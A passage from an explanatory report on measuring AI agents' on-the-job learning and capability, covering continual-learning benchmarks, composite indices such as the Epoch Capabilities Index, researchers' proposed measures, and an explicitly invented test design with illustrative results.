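| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% (±3.0) | $14 |

Both models learned less when they relied on their own notes than when they kept the full history. Mem0, a dedicated memory system, gave GPT-5.4 the same gain as the full history at the same cost, although Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats such systems. The tasks also favour the full history because each has only tens of problems. Over months of work, the history would eventually become too long for the input, and the agent would have to leave some of it out.

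Gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65% in sales forecasting and 44% in the database task. With its full history, Sonnet 4.6 learned almost nothing in a task about disease studies, although experts had confirmed that the task contained a pattern to learn. Agents also tended to keep early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong.

Asawa and colleagues separated the gains an agent makes while conditions stay the same from those it keeps after conditions change. GPT-5.4 with the full history kept almost none of its gain after such a change, even though the old information was still in its input.

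### Learning across a whole project

*Continual Learning Bench* uses many similar problems, but an employee's assignments usually differ and build on one another. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks, each with five such assignments, or levels. In one task, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes notices for customers about chips already sold.

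An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and any level it doesn't reach counts as failed. Its weights stay fixed, but it can keep notes and reusable procedures from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. When it could revise failed work once after some feedback, it passed 47.7%. The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points, but this includes the benefit of having a second try.

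The scores show how well these systems handle connected work, but not how much they learn from it. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing any level it reached would have done about as well as Opus 5:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with feedback | 86% | 57% | 39% | 33% | 23% | 48% |
| Constant 75% chance | 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% | 24% | 46% |

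Opus 5 may well have learned something, because later levels have longer checklists and are probably harder. It may also have reached the later levels mainly in the easier tasks. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to compare its results with and without a memory wipe. They suggest wiping memory before each task, which would show what agents carry over from one project to another.

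The choice of harness made a large difference. With feedback, six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels using a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% using another called OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may help models remember more, or it may just help them do each job better.

The marking adds further uncertainty. An AI grader checks an average of 26.9 items per level, and the agent must pass them all. The grader agrees with people on 96.9% of items, but if its errors were independent, it would mark every item correctly on only about 42% of levels. The errors must cluster or lean towards leniency, since Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels with a single submission. Even so, a small difference between two systems' scores is weak evidence that one is better.

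### Training new facts into the weights

Neither benchmark tests further training, so the evidence on learning through weight updates comes mostly from older and smaller experiments. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on made-up biographies and found that they could store about two bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. This shows that rare facts are harder to store than common ones. But the figures describe models filled to capacity, so they don't mean that a large modern model needs 100 exposures to learn one new fact.

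A model may also store a fact without being able to use it. In an earlier paper in the same series, models that had seen each biography in only one wording could reproduce it but mostly couldn't answer questions about it. Training on several wordings largely solved the problem. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts of the form "this person composed that piece" and then asked who had composed the piece. The models hardly ever answered correctly, although a model usually can when the sentence is in its input.

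A count of exposures to a fact is therefore incomplete unless we also know whether the model had to recite the fact or apply it. For a newcomer at the marketing firm, reciting the rule about price claims is much less useful than noticing that a slogan breaks it.

New training can also damage old skills. *Continual Learning Exam* traces this problem to research from 1989, which showed that a neural network trained on one thing after another can overwrite what it learned first. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. They have tried to prevent it by mixing old examples into the new training, protecting important weights, or training a small set of extra weights while leaving the main model unchanged. To find out whether these methods work, they have to retest the old skills as well as test the new facts. A model that quickly learns a firm's 50 rules but gets noticeably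 worse at programming may be less useful overall.

### Does failure to learn on the job limit AI's usefulness?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that language models' failure to learn on the job limits their usefulness. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten and still hired people, mainly because the people improved. His editors had noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked, without anyone having to design a training programme for each one.

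Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student a note about what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He granted that models pick up his taste within a session after he rewrites a few of their paragraphs, but they lose it when the session ends. He expected session summaries to work badly outside software. Even in software, Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement after condensing its history, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

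He concluded that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped, and that there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his channel as well as a human editor would.

People who replied to the essay agree that learning on the job matters but doubt that it is so large a barrier. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He thinks some fine-tuning (a short round of further training) would probably solve Patel's podcast problems,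 and that making better use of the information in their input may prove to be the main way models learn on the job. One *AI 2027* co-author expects companies to retrain their models every week and later every day, partly on data from real work, and gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028.

The 2026 results support Patel's complaint about summaries. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both learned less from their own notes than from the full history, even in text-based tasks, where he expected summaries to work best. The results also support the reply that long inputs can help a lot. Giving models the full history improved their performance without changing their weights, as did keeping a model's earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. But these gains all came within one continuous task. Six months of a video editor's work, including the footage, is unlikely to fit in a model's input, so the system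 would need good notes or further training.

Frequent retraining is the least tested part of the reply. A firm may state a rule only once, but a developer could have a model write a hundred versions of it and train on those, so a lack of examples needn't be an obstacle. It is less clear who would do this for every client, what it would cost, and how much else the model would forget.

Greenblatt also argued that something other than learning usually holds agents back. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, Opus 5 failed the first level of 25 tasks when it had only one submission. It had no experience of those projects yet, so better memory of them couldn't have helped. These failures accounted for 125 of the levels it lost, more than a third of the total.

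OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents often fail without help, which also counts against the strongest form of Patel's argument. AI can evidently be very useful before it can learn the way a human colleague does, at least in software, which Patel treated as a special case. His forecast about jobs assumed that progress would stop, so later progress can't refute it.

His forecast about the video editor is also still open. The editor would have six months to learn the job, while Opus 5 completed the whole *Continual Learning Exam*, with feedback, in 59 hours.

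## Which measures are still missing, and how could they be built?

Nobody has built a test that lasts six months, as the trial of Patel's video editor would. Shorter tests of chaotic work and learning exist, but their results are in dollars, levels passed or missing facts found, which are hard to compare with one another or with a time horizon. One way to make them comparable is to combine many tests into a single score.

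### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known composite is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it joins 41 benchmarks by using models that have taken several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which resembles the item response theory used for exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

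C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. A score of 12% puts X 20 points below the hard test's difficulty, so the hard test is 20 points harder than the easy one. Model Y takes only the easy test, model Z takes only the hard one, and each scores 50%. Z must then be 20 points more capable than Y, although the two models have no test in common.

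Benchmark slopes differ a lot in practice. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal strength, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together and gives each model a range of plausible values. The unit is arbitrary because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it calls a value on its own "an abstract number". When the index launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability tracked the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85). Naam's benchmark-based horizons rely on a conversion of this kind.

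Combining benchmarks reduces the problem of saturation, because harder tests can still measure models that have saturated easier ones, but some of the tests have to be hard enough. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A hypothetical model with a middling score on one benchmark gets an estimate of 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75 points. If it scores 95% instead, the estimate rises to 176 and the uncertainty to four points.

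### Why a composite can't fill the gap

Two models with identical scores on all 41 benchmarks get the same ECI, because the formula uses only those scores. This is true even if only one of the models can remember what a client told it last month.

Adding one good memory test might not help much. Epoch AI's method gives each benchmark its own slope and noise level. If results on the new test correlated only weakly with results on the others, the method would probably assign it high noise or a shallow slope, and so little influence. That is reasonable for estimating what the benchmarks have in common, but not for measuring an ability that most of them leave out.

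Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model on four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. This is an improvement, but the four scores still come from the same sort of tests.

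The choice of tests can also affect how fast AI seems to progress. For example, the acceleration that Epoch AI found is concentrated in programming and mathematics.

METR's November 2026 update also has a composite, called the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix, separately from the checks on time horizons. It has the same limit, since better modelling can't measure an ability that no task tests. Even a very large number of scores may not be enough. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had results from 212 benchmarks but also used a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and some tests of its own.

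In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues scored ten abilities separately, based on a psychological theory of human intelligence, and gave each a tenth of the total. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-5, and both got almost nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. GPT-5 still got more than half the total marks. A model with no lasting memory and perfect scores on everything else would get 90%, so the separate scores are much more useful here than the total.

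Those two models are now old, and an updated score would depend on whether an agent's saved notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard retrieval from an outside store as a workaround for the missing ability, but an employer would be satisfied if the notes worked.

### What researchers have proposed instead

Ajeya Cotra wants more evidence from inside AI companies. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which she suggests tracking the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Company heads prefer to quote the share of code that AI writes, but that share can reach 90% while people still check every line, in which case Cotra's measure would be zero.

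She also suggests tracking how much authority companies give to AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, her examples include agents that lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan said that seeing this inside AI companies would substantially change his views. But this would measure companies' trust in AI as well as its ability. A company under pressure from rivals might let agents spend more before they are more reliable, so researchers should also count costly mistakes.

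Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but they may have a much stronger unreleased model. Cotra therefore proposes that they report their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

She also wants more randomised trials of how much AI speeds people up. Results so far are mixed. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, while a later trial, which had problems with its method, suggested that AI sped them up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a new design. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

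Everyone in the pilot has the same task, so a model can't look better because people chose easier work for it, as can happen in company records. But the pilot covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and it compares two models with each other, not with people working unaided.

Narayanan is more interested in reliability outside the laboratory. He distinguishes tasks by how much harm an error does. A flawed research report is easy to discard, but a shopping agent can waste money. Cotra asked him about an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said it would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect high costs to last. A field test could therefore ignore price at first and count finished jobs, wrong purchases and the times a person had to step in.

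Some field tests can get harder as AI improves. Narayanan points out that running a successful company means having an edge over competitors, who may be using the same AI. An agent running a company could therefore get better every year without earning any more profit.

Cotra's most ambitious milestone is a self-sufficient AI population. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines this as AI systems that, together with their chips, robots and power supply, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. This milestone is much more concrete than "AGI", but nobody can test it directly, and it would come too late to show early progress in any one ability.

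Work trials are easier to run now, and other employers could repeat Hong's test with work they know well. Audited usage records also have a precedent, since METR obtained non-public information about internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on risk.

### One job in four versions

None of these proposals separates the effect of a vague brief from that of a changing situation. The design below illustrates how a test could measure the two separately in METR's unit. It was devised for this report, and its results are invented.

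A test could use a set of jobs for fictional companies, each of which would take a person between a few minutes and several days. One job might be to make a web page for a product launch. The precise brief gives the audience, the permitted price claims and the style. The vague brief asks for "a fresh page for the launch", and the agent has to find the rest in the company's files or by asking a colleague. In the fixed setting nothing changes, while in the live setting the price changes halfway through and the sales director drops one of the products.

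All four versions should lead to the same finished page so that markers can use the same criteria each time. The precise, fixed version therefore must include the final price and product list from the start. The missing facts must be available to an agent that looks for them, because otherwise the test measures lucky guesses.

An agent without memory of its earlier runs can attempt every version. Its results might look like this, using the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 from the section on time horizons:

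| Version | 50% horizon | Penalty | Success on two-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise brief, fixed setting | 8 hours | none | 77% |
| Vague brief, fixed setting | 2 hours | fourfold | 50% |
| Precise brief, live setting | 4 hours | twofold | 65% |
| Vague brief, live setting | 30 minutes | sixteenfold | 23% |

If the two penalties multiplied, the last horizon would be one hour. It is half that, which means the difficulties make each other worse. An agent that is unsure what the sales director originally wanted may not know what to do when she changes her mind.

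The analysis can estimate all of this at once:

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ − vV − lL − xVL

Here h₀ is the horizon for the precise, fixed version, V is 1 for a vague brief and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 for a live setting and 0 otherwise. In the example, v is 2, l is 1 and x is 1. Researchers could repeat the test with each generation of models. If v shrank, that would mean agents were catching up on vague work.

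All four horizons use the time people take on the precise, fixed version. A vague brief slows people down too, so researchers should also time people on the other versions. If people take twice as long with a vague brief, some of the agent's fourfold penalty reflects extra work that anyone would have to do, and its penalty is only twice theirs.

Using the same human times throughout also removes one source of error from the ratio. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would change eight hours and two hours to about 18 and 4.6 hours, but their ratio would still be four.

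The same ratio can reflect different losses of ability. Because of the flat stretch that Fithian found below 30 minutes, a fall from 20 minutes to five could reflect a much smaller loss than a fall from eight hours to two. Researchers should therefore report success rates next to the ratios. They would also need many jobs to measure the ratio precisely. With 100 two-hour jobs, each attempted once with a precise brief and once with a vague one, a true fourfold penalty could plausibly be measured as anywhere from twofold to sevenfold. A hundred jobs would therefore be enough to detect a penalty, but not to detect its fall from fourfold to threefold.

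### Adding a series to measure learning

Researchers can use the same fictional companies to measure learning. An agent does 20 jobs for one company in random order, keeping its notes and history, and then another copy does the same jobs with its memory wiped before each one. With 20 companies, researchers would have 100 results for the first five positions and 100 for the last five, enough to roughly estimate the agent's horizon at the start and at the end.

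Suppose the agent's horizon on vague jobs in a live setting rises from 30 minutes to two hours by the end, while the horizon of the copy without memory stays at 30 minutes. By learning, the agent would have recovered two of the four doublings it lost to chaos. This would be a useful result, because a brief is only vague to someone who doesn't know the company, and after ten jobs an agent that learns well should know what this sales director means by "fresh".

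New human hires would also have to do some of the series, since nobody knows how much a person would gain from 20 such jobs. To test whether the learning lasts, researchers could have the agent work for another company for a week and then return. They could also change a rule halfway through the series to see whether the agent stops following the old one.

### What stands in the way

Human timing is probably the largest expense. Getting three successful timings for each of the four versions of a job would take 24 attempts if half fail, as they did on METR's longer tasks. Each attempt needs a new person, because anyone who has done one version already knows the job. At $50 an hour, an eight-hour job would cost $9,600 and a month-long one $192,000. Ten month-long jobs would cost nearly $2 million, not counting the agents or the marking. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* says many academics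 were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of hard science questions, cost $100,000.

A cheaper plan would time people on all four versions of jobs that take up to a day, but only on the precise, fixed version of longer jobs. *BRIDGE*, which infers human times from models' results, could supply some of the missing times, and its estimates reproduce METR's exponential trend with a doubling time of about six months. But its link between difficulty and human time comes from tidy tasks, so somebody would have to check it on chaotic ones. Testers could also save money by stopping everyone after a fixed number of hours and comparing how far they got, as METR's pilot suggests.

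Leaks would damage this design even more than training on similar problems, which *How to game the METR plot* warned about. If a precise brief leaked, a model trained on it would already know the facts missing from the vague version, and the vagueness penalty would shrink without the model having really improved. Each version could use a different company with different facts, but then the versions would no longer be exactly equal in difficulty.

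Models may also outgrow the test before it is finished. METR couldn't put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks, and said it would need to develop more tasks. With horizons growing about tenfold a year, a suite that takes a year to build should include jobs at least ten times as long as those today's agents can finish. If the penalty in the example didn't change, the vague, live version would stay useful for about 14 months after the precise, fixed one became too easy. But once the precise version's horizon is too long to measure, researchers can give only a minimum for the penalty.

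Fictional companies avoid the problem of private data, but somebody still has to check whether penalties measured on them match those in real work, and AI companies own the records needed to do so. Cotra considered having an outside body publish combined figures for the industry, but thinks there are so few companies that people could guess each one's figures. A government agency could collect the data in confidence, much as central banks do with data on financial risks. Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra also doubts this would work, because a small agency short of technical staff would struggle to interpret indicators that are still changing.

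METR tried an intermediate approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss after Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports Cotra's case for letting more people examine it.

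Checking the vagueness penalty would require companies to disclose much less. A company could have an auditor group a sample of past requests by how precise they were and how long the work would take a person, then publish only each group's success rate.
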